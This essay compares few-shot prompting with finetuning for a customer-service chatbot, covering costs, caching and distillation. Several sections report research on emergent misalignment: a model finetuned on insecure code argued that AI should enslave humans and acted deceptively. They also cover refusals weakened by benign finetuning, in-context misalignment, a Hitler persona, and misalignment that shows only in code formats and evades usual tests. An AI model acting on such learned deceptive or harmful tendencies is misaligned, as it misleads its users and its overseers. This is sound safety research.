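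The prompted model did better on both tests. The gap was widest on a set of fictional celebrities from earlier research, where the training sentences gave a name first and then a description. Each model had to choose which of four names matched a description. The prompted model was nearly always right, while guessing would have scored 25%. The finetuned model was nearly always wrong because it kept choosing names that had come last in other training sentences.

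The finetuning loss helps to explain why a model finetuned on a comparison can fail to infer its reverse. Training on "femp are more dangerous than glon" makes "glon" more likely after the first five words, but the loss doesn't require the model to change what it predicts after "glon are". When the sentence is in the prompt instead, the model can read both names together and apply what it already knows about comparisons.

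Finetuning worked better when the facts supported one another. In a set of 2,200 short articles about 110 invented categories, the finetuned model got some reversals right, perhaps because other sentences implied the same answer. The prompted model still outperformed it overall, though its prompt included only about an eighth of the articles. When the articles stated a single fact about a category, prompting had almost no advantage.

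Lampinen and colleagues also had a model read the facts in its prompt and write out reversals and other consequences, which they added to the training set. Finetuning on the larger set often matched or beat prompting.

The cleaning company could use the same method for its safety warnings. Suppose it finetunes the chatbot on the sentence "Never use our drain cleaner after bleach". A customer who has already poured the drain cleaner may ask what to avoid next, so the training set should also include the reverse warning, never to use bleach after the drain cleaner. The experiments tested facts rather than manners, on one model that is now old. The prompts were also much longer than a few-shot prompt would be, so the results don't show that six examples of a kind refusal would generalize better than training on hundreds.

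### Producing more of the same pattern

Finetuning came out ahead in the artificial languages that Ghosh and colleagues taught to 18 open models. Each language has a grammar that determines which strings are valid. In one of them, strings contain blocks like these:

| Block | Allowed forms |
|---|---|
| A | 6 5, or 6 4 5 |
| B | 9 8 7, or 8 7 |
| C | 3 1, or 1 2 3 |

One rule lets the blocks appear in the order A, B, C or B, C, A. A string can therefore contain "6 5 9 8 7 3 1" but not "6 5 9 8 7 3 2", because no rule allows a 2 after a 3. A model that has learned the language should assign higher probability to valid strings than to strings with one such error. The researchers measured this with AUROC.

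Every finetuned model scored above 0.99 when given enough training strings, such as 512. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, model family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen. Three models, including Mistral-7B, did nearly as well with prompting as with finetuning on the same number of examples. Prompting was also more sensitive to the symbols used, and did worst when the language consisted of tokens that were rare in the model's pretraining data.

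The researchers then changed between one and five of the grammar's rules and tested the models on the altered languages without teaching them again. Finetuning lost its lead, and both methods did well on the language closest to the original and poorly on the others. The two methods may not tie on ordinary text. On MNLI, finetuning did better than prompting outside the training distribution, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute to problems with the dataset, such as overlap with pretraining data. They tested base models of up to 13 billion parameters and used only full finetuning, so assistants trained with LoRA could behave differently.

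The two studies test different skills, so their results are compatible. The invented languages require more strings of a familiar kind, which finetuning on many examples teaches well. The invented facts require a conclusion that no example states, and a model can draw it more easily when the facts are in its context. Refusing another question about toxic gas is like the first task, while working out that a new product poses the same danger takes inference, like the second. Finetuned safety behaviour can fail to carry over, as the PsychoSafe model's low refusal rate on XSTest suggests.

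### When narrow training makes a model broadly harmful

A model that learns from narrow bad examples can then behave badly across a broad range of subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. When given prompts unrelated to code, the model argued that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. This did not happen when the training requests gave a harmless reason for wanting flawed code, such as teaching a security class.

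Developers have also seen behaviours spread unexpectedly in products. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites an OpenAI report of a quirk that was meant for one persona but appeared throughout a deployed model.

The spread is possible because narrow training data fits more than one rule. A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad medical advice, or to give bad advice about everything. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, compared the two solutions. The broad one had a lower loss on the training data and held up better when the researchers disturbed the model slightly. A model can still learn the narrow rule if the developer adds a penalty to the loss:

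loss = loss on the training answers + λ × KL

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The broad rule changes answers on many subjects, so it incurs a larger penalty. Experts surveyed in advance failed to predict emergent misalignment, so developers shouldn't rely on intuition about what a model will learn from a training set.

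The cleaning company could cause a mild version of this by accident if it finetunes the chatbot on old support transcripts, some of which show employees dismissing safety warnings to close a call quickly. The model might learn to be careless about ventilation, or careless in general.

### Predicting how far the behaviour spreads

One popular explanation for the spread is that the model adopts a different character, in line with the persona account of Marks and colleagues. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this, arguing that the spread is ordinary generalization from the training data. They finetuned six open models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, then asked each one 822 questions from real chats. Before finetuning, they measured how close each model's internal state on each question was to its average state on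 the training questions.

After finetuning, models gave more harmful answers to questions closer to the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. This probably overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because the researchers grouped similar questions and reported the layer that predicted best. The judge model's scores also correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.60).

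The format of the data mattered as well as its content. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its meaning, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. They also questioned an earlier finding, which Soligo and colleagues also report, that misaligned models share a single internal direction. In one Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice were very similar (a cosine of 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04).

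A model prompted to play an evil character gave harmful answers regardless of how close the question was to the training data. Finetuning therefore doesn't completely change the model's character. A weaker version of the persona account could still be right if the bad character appears more readily in contexts similar to the training data.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a simple relationship between the rate of bad behaviour on the training subject and the rate on another subject:

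z(rate elsewhere) = α + β × z(rate on the training subject)

Here z is the normal-curve conversion from the d′ formula, and α and β are constants for each pair of subjects. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.8, a model that gives unsafe answers to 16% of medical questions would give them to about 10% of questions about home repairs. The home-repair figure would be 31% for a model at 50% on medical questions, and 62% for a model at 84%.

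Five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters followed roughly the same line for each pair of subjects. Training for longer or at a higher learning rate moved a model along the line. For Qwen2.5-14B, changing the LoRA rank or the weight decay (which keeps weights small) altered the slope by at most 0.13. A developer can therefore use these settings to reduce the spread only by teaching the intended behaviour less well.

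Choosing which layers to train made more difference. With medical advice as the training subject and home repairs as the test, the slope was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. In one example, a model trained in its last three layers still gave unsafe medical advice but answered the home repair question safely. But sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, spread almost completely whichever layers they trained.

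The line is also less reliable for models that weren't used to fit it, explaining a median of 67% of the variation in unsafe behaviour and 94% in sycophancy. Mukherjee and colleagues tested only unwanted behaviours, so no one knows whether kind refusals would follow a similar line. If they did, a company would want a steep slope for the refusals and a shallow one for everything else.

### Ordinary training data can weaken refusals

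Finetuning can make a model less safe even when every training answer is harmless. In November 2026, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, reported on seven chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They trained each model with LoRA on 1,600 examples from one of five datasets and repeated every run three times, which gave 21 runs per dataset. They counted a refusal as weakened if the harmful compliance rate rose by at least 10 percentage points:

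| Training data | Content | Runs with weakened refusal | Median rise in compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly | General instructions | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca | Coding instructions | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 3 of 21 | Small in six of seven models |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 of 21 | Small |

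Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused to explain how to rob a bank before it was trained on Alpaca, but started to lay out a plan afterward. After the same amount of training on arithmetic, it still refused. All three bad results for GSM8K came from OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance with harmful requests rose by 23 to 35 points. A dataset that is safe for one model may therefore not be safe for another.

Full finetuning increased harmful compliance more than LoRA did. On the three instruction datasets, Llama's harmful compliance rate rose from 0.7% to between 34% and 59% with LoRA, and to between 54% and 84% with full finetuning. Runs that differed only in their random seed had compliance rates a median of 5 percentage points apart, and in one case 26 points apart.

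The researchers then checked whether the models had lost the ability to recognize harmful requests. For each original model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal state, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They applied these probes to 138 finetuned models, including some from further experiments. At the last token of the request, the probes distinguished the two almost perfectly in every model, even one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

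The change appeared at the last token before the answer begins. Where refusals had weakened, the distance there between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size, compared with 87% where they hadn't. So the models still represent a request as harmful, but they refuse less often. Cao and colleagues don't claim to know why. One possibility is that training on Alpaca's answers, which nearly always do what the user asks, makes a cooperative opening more likely after any request.

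A company with access to the model's internals could use such a probe as an extra filter. It would need to test the probe on its own traffic first, because the probes were much less accurate on requests from other sources, especially harmless ones written to look harmful.

The cleaning company's ordinary customer questions are more like the Alpaca data than like arithmetic problems, so the company should retest the chatbot's refusals after finetuning, even if it only trains the chatbot to write shorter answers about stains. Mixing refusals into the training set, as Bianchi and colleagues did, is a sensible precaution.

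### Bad examples in a prompt

The team that discovered emergent misalignment tried to reproduce it with examples in a prompt and failed. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) reports that it did occur in models from the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen families when the prompt contained narrow examples of bad behaviour followed by harmless questions about other subjects. Larger models were usually more susceptible, and reasoning before answering did not reliably prevent the effect.

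Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, ran further tests on newer models. The effect varies greatly from model to model:

| Bad examples in the prompt | Models | Misaligned answers to other questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Some of those tested by Afonin and colleagues | The effect first appears |
| 8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 30% |
| 16 | Four families tested by Afonin and colleagues | 1% to 24% |
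| Up to 128 | Open Qwen and Mistral models | No consistent effect |

These rates come from different tests, so they don't show that eight examples do more harm than sixteen. In Gemini, however, the effect of bad financial advice was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer prompts, as the model refused more often. Liu and colleagues found no effect in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5.

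The examples could affect answers on quite different subjects. Given eight examples of reckless advice, Gemini generated a reply advising someone who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off their existing social support. When the researchers removed every test question related to money, physical risk, medicine, crime or vulnerable people, about 30% of Gemini's answers to the remaining questions were still misaligned.

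Afonin and colleagues suspected that a model's training to be safe conflicts with its training to follow the pattern in the prompt. To test this, they added instructions about which to prioritize. Telling the model to prioritize safety reduced misaligned answers, and telling it to prioritize the context increased them. This fits their explanation but is fairly weak evidence for it, because a model that simply obeys instructions would behave the same way.

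Liu and colleagues ran a stronger test by keeping the bad advice the same and changing how the prompt presented it. When the prompt presented the advice as documents to consult instead of as the assistant's earlier answers, fewer than 1% of Gemini's answers were misaligned. Labelling the question-and-answer pairs as negative examples also prevented the effect. But the rate rose to 68% when the prompt asked the model to continue in the style of the documents. The same request did not raise the rate when the documents contained safe advice. Frequent misalignment therefore required both bad advice and a prompt that encouraged the model to imitate it.

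Few-shot prompting gives the model that reason, so the content of the examples matters a great deal. If the cleaning company retrieves old transcripts automatically, a few careless replies could affect answers on other subjects. If the software needs transcripts only for information, it should present them as reference material. In a test of two attacks that told the model to imitate bad advice, a system message describing the advice as untrusted evidence reduced misaligned answers from 40–56% to 0 out of 105.

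Examples in a prompt can also weaken trained refusals. *What do safety-aligned LLMs learn from mixed compliance demonstrations?* found that even harmless examples can raise or lower compliance with harmful requests, depending on the model.

Harmless facts can change a model's character if they point to a particular person. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B details from Hitler's life, such as his birthplace and favourite music, as answers to personal questions. With about six of them in the prompt, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. The change followed the S-shaped curve that Bigelow and colleagues had described. The model's alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100 on five questions about other subjects, and from 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38 questions.

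The researchers think the prompted model is largely role-playing, since it often infers that the user wants a character. Their early results suggest that finetuning produces a persona that the model is less likely to treat as role-play. Few-shot prompting also failed when the examples didn't point to a well-known character. Putting up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names in the prompt had essentially no effect, although earlier researchers had changed models' behaviour by finetuning on the same data.

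### Undoing each method

A company can undo few-shot prompting in new conversations by deleting the examples. In a conversation already under way, the model's earlier replies stay in the prompt but may have little effect. When Liu and colleagues put harmful answers in the conversation history of Gemini and Grok, fewer than 5% of later answers were misaligned unless the user asked for more of the same.

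Finetuning is just as easy to undo completely if the company kept the original weights, or used LoRA and stored the correction in a separate file. Removing a side effect while keeping the intended behaviour is harder.

More training can restore a model's safety, as a handful of refusals did in the experiments by Zhang, He and colleagues, but it can also leave problems that ordinary tests miss. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, finetuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless exchanges. The model's answers to the usual test questions were almost never misaligned. When it was instructed to format its answers as Python code, 0.41% were misaligned, about ten times the rate on the usual questions. That is only about ten answers in 2,400, but the original model gave none.

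Mixing good data with the bad from the start hid much more of the misalignment. When insecure code made up 20% of the training set, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the usual questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when it had to answer in the code format. For GPT-4.1, the figure in the code format was 31.2%.

The same problem affects the finding that giving a harmless reason for requesting flawed code prevents emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data in which users ask for flawed code for a class. The model behaved well on the usual questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect.

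Counterexamples in the prompt are another possible repair, and they work better when the model has been finetuned only lightly. Berczi and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on 90 facts about Hitler, then gave it examples of an ordinary AI assistant answering similar personal questions. The examples recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five. In the lightly trained models, the first four to eight examples made the Hitler persona more likely, perhaps because their format resembled the training data. A company using a prompt to correct a finetuned model should therefore test that prompt.

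### What to measure after either method

The company should run the same tests before and after the change:

1. **Target behaviour:** Use new requests, including some about products and in wordings that the examples don't cover.
2. **Refusals:** Measure both harmful compliance and over-refusal, even if the examples have nothing to do with safety.
3. **Unrelated questions:** Ask about subjects such as loneliness or money, and have someone read the answers for reckless or hostile advice.
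4. **Questions that resemble the examples:** Repeat the unrelated questions in the format of the training data or with a mention of cleaning products. This can reveal behaviour that appears only in a familiar context.
5. **Facts:** If the examples teach facts, ask about them in reverse and in combination.
6. **General ability:** Compare scores on an exam that has nothing to do with the examples.

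The company should repeat these tests whenever it changes the examples in a prompt and after every finetuning run, since two runs on the same data can produce considerably different models. With adaptive selection, it should test the whole system, including the retrieval software.

Detecting rare failures also requires testing many answers. If a model misbehaves in 0.41% of its answers, a test of 100 answers will contain no bad ones about two-thirds of the time. A test would need about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

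## What each method costs, and moving examples from prompt to weights

Both methods need those tests, so testing makes little difference to their relative cost. They differ more in when the company pays. Most of the cost of finetuning comes before the chatbot answers any customers, while examples in a prompt add a little to the cost of every answer.

| Cost | Few-shot prompting | Finetuning |
|---|---|---|
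| Labelling | A handful of replies, or a pool of about 100 | Often several hundred replies |
| Training | None | A few dollars of computing and some days of work |
| Testing | After each change to the examples | After each training run |
| Tokens per request | Examples, question and answer | Question and answer |
| Delay | The model reads the examples first | None added |
| Hosting | The provider's usual price | Sometimes a higher price, or rented hardware |
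| Replacing the model | Test again, perhaps choose new examples | Train and test again |

The upfront cost is mostly labour. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, gives the cost of training GPT-4.1 mini as $5 per million tokens. Training on 500 examples of 300 tokens each, three times over, would cost $2.25. If the cleaning company already has eight good replies for its prompt, writing the other 492 at five minutes each would take 41 hours. Setting up and checking the training would take another nine, so at $40 an hour, finetuning would cost about $2,000 more upfront than prompting. A smaller set may be enough. In *When to Fine-Tune — and When Not To*, the AI educator Andrew Ng reports good results with 100 examples or fewer in some applications.

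Examples also slow the model down. In *COLD-Steer*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) found that Llama-2-7b-chat took about four times as long on a set of test questions when the prompt had ten examples as when it had none.

### The break-even number of requests

Let F be the fixed cost of finetuning beyond that of prompting, k the number of examples, L their average length in tokens and c the price per input token. The examples then cost kLc per request. If serving the tuned model costs d more per request, finetuning pays for itself after

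N = F / (kLc − d)

requests. Eight examples of 250 tokens, at $1 per million tokens, cost $0.002 a request. With F = $2,000 and d = 0, finetuning pays after one million requests. If caching cuts the price of the examples to a tenth, it pays after ten million. If d is as large as kLc or larger, it never pays.

The company also has to reach N before the provider retires the model. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, after 16 months. A company would need about 2,000 requests a day to reach a million in that time, and 20,000 a day to reach ten million. It can reuse the labelled replies with the next model, so the second round of finetuning costs less than the first. A company that uses a prompt also has to retest it when the model changes, because an order of examples that works well on one model may not work well on the next.

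The formula assumes that both versions of the chatbot behave equally well, but a small difference in quality can matter more than the price of tokens. If a bad reply costs the company $50 to fix, a version that gives one fewer bad reply per 10,000 requests saves $0.005 per request. That is more than twice the uncached cost of the eight examples.

### How caching changes the sum

As a model reads a prompt, it computes internal states for each token, called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. With prompt caching, the provider stores these states for the opening of the prompt and reuses them when another request begins with exactly the same tokens. If one token changes, the stored states from that token onward can't be reused.

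OpenAI charges 1.25 times the ordinary price to store the opening of a prompt for at least 30 minutes. Reading it back costs a tenth of the ordinary price on most recent models and a twentieth on a few. At the one-tenth rate, using the same opening in ten requests costs 2.15 times the ordinary price of processing it once, instead of ten times. That averages about a fifth of the full price per request, so a saving of 90% requires many more requests each time the opening is stored.

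A chatbot with few customers may not benefit from caching. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes a default lifetime of five minutes, which restarts at each use. If the cleaning company gets one message every ten minutes, the stored examples will always have expired, and the company will pay 25% more than it would without caching. A one-hour lifetime would solve this, though writing to the cache would then cost twice the ordinary price.

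A prompt must have at least 512 tokens to be cached on current Claude models and 1,024 on OpenAI's models since GPT-5.6, so adding examples can lower the bill. Three examples of 250 tokens each are too short for OpenAI to cache, and sending them in ten requests costs as much as 7,500 ordinary tokens. Five examples are long enough, and sending them in ten requests costs only as much as about 2,700. The company could use the two extra examples to show harmless questions that look dangerous.

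The position of the examples also affects their cost. From GPT-6.2 on, one of OpenAI's interfaces moves text in its top-level instructions field to the end of the prompt, and OpenAI charges full price for it every time. The examples should go in a developer message at the start instead.

The table repeats the break-even calculation with current list prices, again for 2,000 tokens of examples, F = $2,000 and d = 0. The last column assumes enough traffic to make the cost of storing the examples negligible.

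| Model | Input price per million tokens | Cached price | Break-even without caching | Break-even with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | 10 million | 100 million |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $0.05 | 1 million | 20 million |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.10 | 500,000 | 10 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | 250,000 | 5 million |
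| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | 125,000 | 5 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | 100,000 | 1 million |

With caching, finetuning just to avoid paying for examples in the prompt makes sense only for very busy services. On the cheapest models, the eight examples cost $20 per million requests, so it would take a hundred million requests to recover even $2,000 spent on finetuning.

Falling input prices raise the break-even point. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives an input price of $8 per million tokens, down from $10 for Fable 5.1. That cut alone raises the uncached break-even point from 100,000 requests to 125,000.

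Many-shot prompts can be long enough to incur a higher price per token. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. Without caching, a prompt with 390 examples of 250 tokens each costs about one cent, while one with 410 costs about five cents.

### Which models customers can finetune

OpenAI's customers can't finetune any of its leading models, although the table treats every model as if customers could. In May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting finetuning jobs from organizations that had never run one. In July it also excluded those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers lose access on January 6, 2027.

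OpenAI lists finetuning prices for only two models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and both will shut down on January 14, 2027, along with their tuned versions. A model tuned on December 5 would last 40 days and would have to handle 25,000 requests a day to reach a million. OpenAI gave three months' notice of this shutdown, although its policy is to give at least six for generally available models.

Finetuning GPT-4.1 mini would lose money however long the model lasted. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as its replacement, and Luna is much cheaper. Suppose a customer's message has 200 tokens and the reply has 150:

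| Chatbot | Cost per million requests |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna with eight cached examples | $115 |
| GPT-6 Luna with eight uncached examples | $295 |
| Tuned GPT-4.1 mini without examples | $640 |

Serving the tuned model costs $545 more per million requests than serving Luna without examples, while adding the examples to Luna's prompt costs at most $200. So d exceeds kLc, and finetuning never saves money. This assumes that both models write replies of equal length. If Luna wrote about 1,050 extra tokens of reasoning per reply, the tuned model would cost the same as Luna with cached examples.

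Other companies still offer finetuning. The software company Tessl wrote after OpenAI's announcement that enterprise customers can finetune Gemini models through Google's Vertex AI and Claude models through Amazon Bedrock. These services may not accept the newest models, so a company should check the current list before writing examples.

Anyone with suitable hardware can finetune an open model with LoRA and keep the result. Ng considers this an advantage of open models, because no provider can withdraw them from service. The cost of hosting then becomes part of d. Renting a graphics processor at a hypothetical $2 an hour costs about $1,460 a month. At 100,000 requests a month, that is about 1.5 cents per request, more than seven times the uncached price of the eight examples on Terra. At ten million requests a month, it falls to about 0.015 cents per request.

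### Finetuning a smaller model

Finetuning saves much more if it lets the company switch to a smaller model. Liu, Tam and colleagues made an early case for this in their 2022 paper, *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*. They added a small set of parameters to T0, an open model with 11 billion parameters, and trained only those. They then compared it with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, which was given worked examples in its prompt. T0 averaged 72.4% on tasks that were not part of its earlier training, and GPT-3 averaged 66.6%.

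GPT-3 used over a thousand times as much computation as T0 to answer one question, partly because it was 16 times larger and partly because it had to process the examples in its prompt. Finetuning T0 took about as much computation as 20 of GPT-3's answers, so N is only about 20 by this measure, which excludes the cost of labour. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from finetuning and how much from starting with T0, which its developers had already trained on many tasks.

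At today's prices, Claude Opus 5.5 with eight cached examples would answer the cleaning company's customers for about $4,200 per million requests, including $3,000 for the replies. If a tuned small model did equally well at Luna's prices, it would cost $95 per million requests. That would make d negative, and finetuning would pay for itself after about 490,000 requests instead of five million. But the company should first try the small model with examples in its prompt, which costs only $115 per million requests.

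Ng also recommends finetuning when prompting stalls just short of the required accuracy, or when a style is too idiosyncratic to describe. He estimates that about 75% of the teams he sees finetuning could get good results with simpler methods. His estimate is an impression from the companies he works with rather than a survey result, but the prices above also favour simpler methods.

### Why adaptive selection defeats the cache

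Adaptive selection changes the examples with every customer's message, so the provider never finds a matching opening in its cache and the company pays full price for all of them. On GPT-6.1 Terra, eight adaptive examples cost as much as 160 fixed ones read from the cache. Anthropic warns that if the software marks changing text for caching, the company pays even more, because it is charged the higher price for storing the text each time and never reads it back.

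An adaptive method therefore has to beat a much larger fixed set, and the advantage of retrieved examples over random ones shrinks as the prompt grows. Golchin and colleagues designed their combination of fixed and retrieved examples for this situation:

1. Draw between 30 and 180 examples at random, put them at the start of every prompt and cache them.
2. When a query arrives, find the 20 examples whose embeddings are most similar to it.
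3. Put those 20 after the cached examples, followed by the query.

A second version replaces the random examples with a varied fixed set. It clusters the embeddings of the test questions and picks the labelled examples closest to each cluster's average.

The researchers tested both versions on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with tasks that included mathematics and choosing the right software tool. Both matched or beat a prompt in which every example was similar to the query. They calculated that the cost was about half as much with 50 examples and a tenth with 200.

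These savings refer to attention, the part of the computation that compares tokens with one another. For a new prompt of n tokens, it grows with n². If c tokens come from the cache, s belong to the retrieved examples and t to the query, it grows with

c(s + t) + (s + t)²

If the query is as long as one example and we measure length in examples instead of tokens, a new prompt with 200 examples needs 201² = 40,401 comparisons. If 180 of the examples are cached, only the other 20 and the query need processing, which takes 180 × 21 + 21² = 4,221 comparisons, or about a tenth as many.

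A customer who pays by the token saves less. If cached tokens are billed at a tenth of the normal price, the bill falls from 201 units to 180 × 0.1 + 21 = 39, about a fifth of the original. The 20 retrieved examples make up half of that, so a company should retrieve only as many as it needs. On Terra, the cleaning company could cache 40 examples and retrieve four more, two refused and two answered, for 25% less than eight adaptive examples.

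Mixing similar and random examples sometimes worked better than using either kind alone. When the task was choosing tools, similar examples gave almost no improvement over an empty prompt, random ones helped, and the mixture helped more. The mixture also worked with a pool of only 100 examples. Prompts that included some examples twice, because they were similar to the query, did about 3% to 6% better than prompts that included the whole pool once.

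Golchin and colleagues did not test refusals. The clustering version also had access to the test questions (without their answers) when it chose the fixed set. A developer would not have users' questions in advance and could only approximate them with past messages.

### Distilling the prompt into the weights

A developer can also use the examples once, to train the model, and then leave them out. In context distillation, the prompted model acts as a teacher for a copy of itself that doesn't see the prompt. Askell, Bai and colleagues described the method in 2021, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. For the cleaning company, the steps would be:

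1. Collect a few thousand customer messages, adding dangerous questions and harmless look-alikes, since real traffic contains few. None of them needs a handwritten answer.
2. Put the eight examples before each message and have the model reply. Record the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens.
3. Train the copy to give similar probabilities when it reads the message alone.
4. Test the copy and deploy it without the examples.

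If C stands for the examples and θ₀ for the original weights, the training in step 3 minimizes

loss = KL( P(answer | C, question; θ₀) ‖ P(answer | question; θ) )

Soligo and colleagues used KL divergence to keep a finetuned model close to the original. Here it pulls the model towards its own prompted behaviour. Ordinary finetuning trains the model on one wording of each answer, whereas with this loss it also learns which other wordings are likely under the prompt. If the provider doesn't reveal the probabilities, the developer can finetune on the prompted model's replies, which carry less information.

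Askell and colleagues used a prompt of about 4,600 words containing 14 invented conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The distilled model did about as well as the prompted one on their tests of those qualities, and its entire context window was free for the user's input.

Context distillation reduces F because the model writes the training answers. At Terra's prices, 3,000 replies would cost under $10, even without caching. Google halves its prices for batch jobs, which suit this work because no customer is waiting. If F falls to $500, the break-even point at $0.002 a request falls to 250,000 requests.

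However, the distilled chatbot also copies its teacher's mistakes. If the prompted chatbot refuses to explain how to kill mould, the distilled one will learn to refuse too, so an employee should remove bad replies before training. Dherin and colleagues' result also implies that, even in principle, a single set of new weights can only approximate a prompt's effect.

*Cartridges*, a 2025 successor by Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, shrinks the cache without changing the weights. The researchers had a model generate conversations about a long document, then trained a small set of keys and values so that the model, given only those, would respond as if the whole document were in its prompt. On long documents, this matched ordinary prompting with about 39 times less memory. The method could also compress hundreds of examples, but the developer would need access to the model's internals.

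In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues used two copies of a model and gave one of them, the teacher, a worked example in its prompt. The other copy wrote a reply without the example and was trained to match the teacher's probabilities at each step. The trained model was more accurate on new skills than with ordinary supervised finetuning, and its old skills were damaged less. This method should also help avoid the problem Menezes and colleagues had with DPO, because the training covers the words the model actually starts its replies with.

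### Training on conclusions drawn from the prompt

Distillation transfers the prompted model's answers to the questions a developer has collected. Lampinen and colleagues instead trained on conclusions that a model drew from the facts in its prompt. They generated this extra data in two ways:

- **One sentence at a time:** The prompt shows a few statements with their rephrasings and reversals, then gives the model a new statement to treat in the same way. From "trillips are taller than zax", for example, the model should infer that zax are shorter than trillips.
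- **With all the data in view:** The prompt contains the whole training set, followed by one document from it. The model writes out everything that follows from that document in combination with the rest.

They added the results to the original data and finetuned Gemini 1.5 Flash for 200 to 1,000 steps. On the fictional celebrities, this brought the finetuned model up to about the level of the prompted one. The extra data even helped with reworded versions of facts that the model had trained on directly. It helped little with categories that had only one stated fact in the training set.

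Splitting documents into separate sentences for training made the extra data more useful. Lampinen and colleagues think this breaks up accidental associations between neighbouring sentences. On the set of short articles, splitting worsened finetuning without the extra data, so it isn't a safe default.

In the second way, the model rereads the whole training set for every document. With 100 documents of 200 tokens each, that comes to two million input tokens. The provider can cache the training set because it comes at the start of every prompt, which would cut the cost of reading it on Terra from about $2 to between 10 and 15 cents.

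The cleaning company could try the first way on its refusals by having the model turn each refused question into an instruction with the same purpose. This would provide the variety of phrasing that Bianchi and colleagues found important. Lampinen and colleagues tested facts and, briefly, invented procedures, so it is unknown whether refusals would benefit.

### COLD-Steer, a training step at run time

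Sharma and Trivedi's method, COLD-Steer, estimates how one step of training on the examples would change the model's internal state, then adds that change while the model runs. This is a form of activation steering, so it neither puts the examples in the prompt nor changes the weights. It builds on the resemblance between learning from a prompt and a step of gradient descent.

The more accurate version, COLD-FD, works as follows:

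1. Run the model on N examples and compute g, the sum of the gradients of their losses. This gives the direction in weight space that would raise the loss fastest.
2. When a query x arrives, run the model on it with its original weights θ and record the internal state Z at one layer.
3. Run it again with the weights shifted very slightly to θ + εg, where ε is one millionth.
4. Scale up the difference, reverse its direction and add it to the internal state:

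ΔZ = −(η / εN) × [Z(x; θ + εg) − Z(x; θ)]

Here η sets the steering strength. Suppose there are two examples, η is 1, and one number in the internal state is 3.000000 with the original weights and 3.000002 with the shifted ones. The difference divided by εN is 1, so the method lowers that number from 3 to 2.

A simpler version, COLD-Kernel, computes the gradient of the loss on each example with respect to the model's internal state, then subtracts the average gradient from that state. The correction is the same for every query, so the model runs only once per query. The familiar steering vector, a difference between average states, is a special case with a particular loss.

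Sharma and Trivedi tested seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy, by asking models to choose between two answers. They gave each steering method 50 random pairs of wanted and unwanted answers. Averaged over the seven behaviours, models chose the wanted answer this often:

| Method | Llama-2-7b-chat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 62% | 49% |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 56% | Not tested |
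| Difference between average states | 72% | 53% |
| Trained steering vector | 69% | 57% |
| COLD-Kernel | 63% | 49% |
| COLD-FD | 84% | 93% |

COLD-FD clearly did best, but the comparison with prompting is weak. Fifty examples would not fit in Llama 2's prompt, so the prompted model had only ten, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. On the version of Llama 2 without chat training, COLD-FD raised the average only from 55% to 61%.

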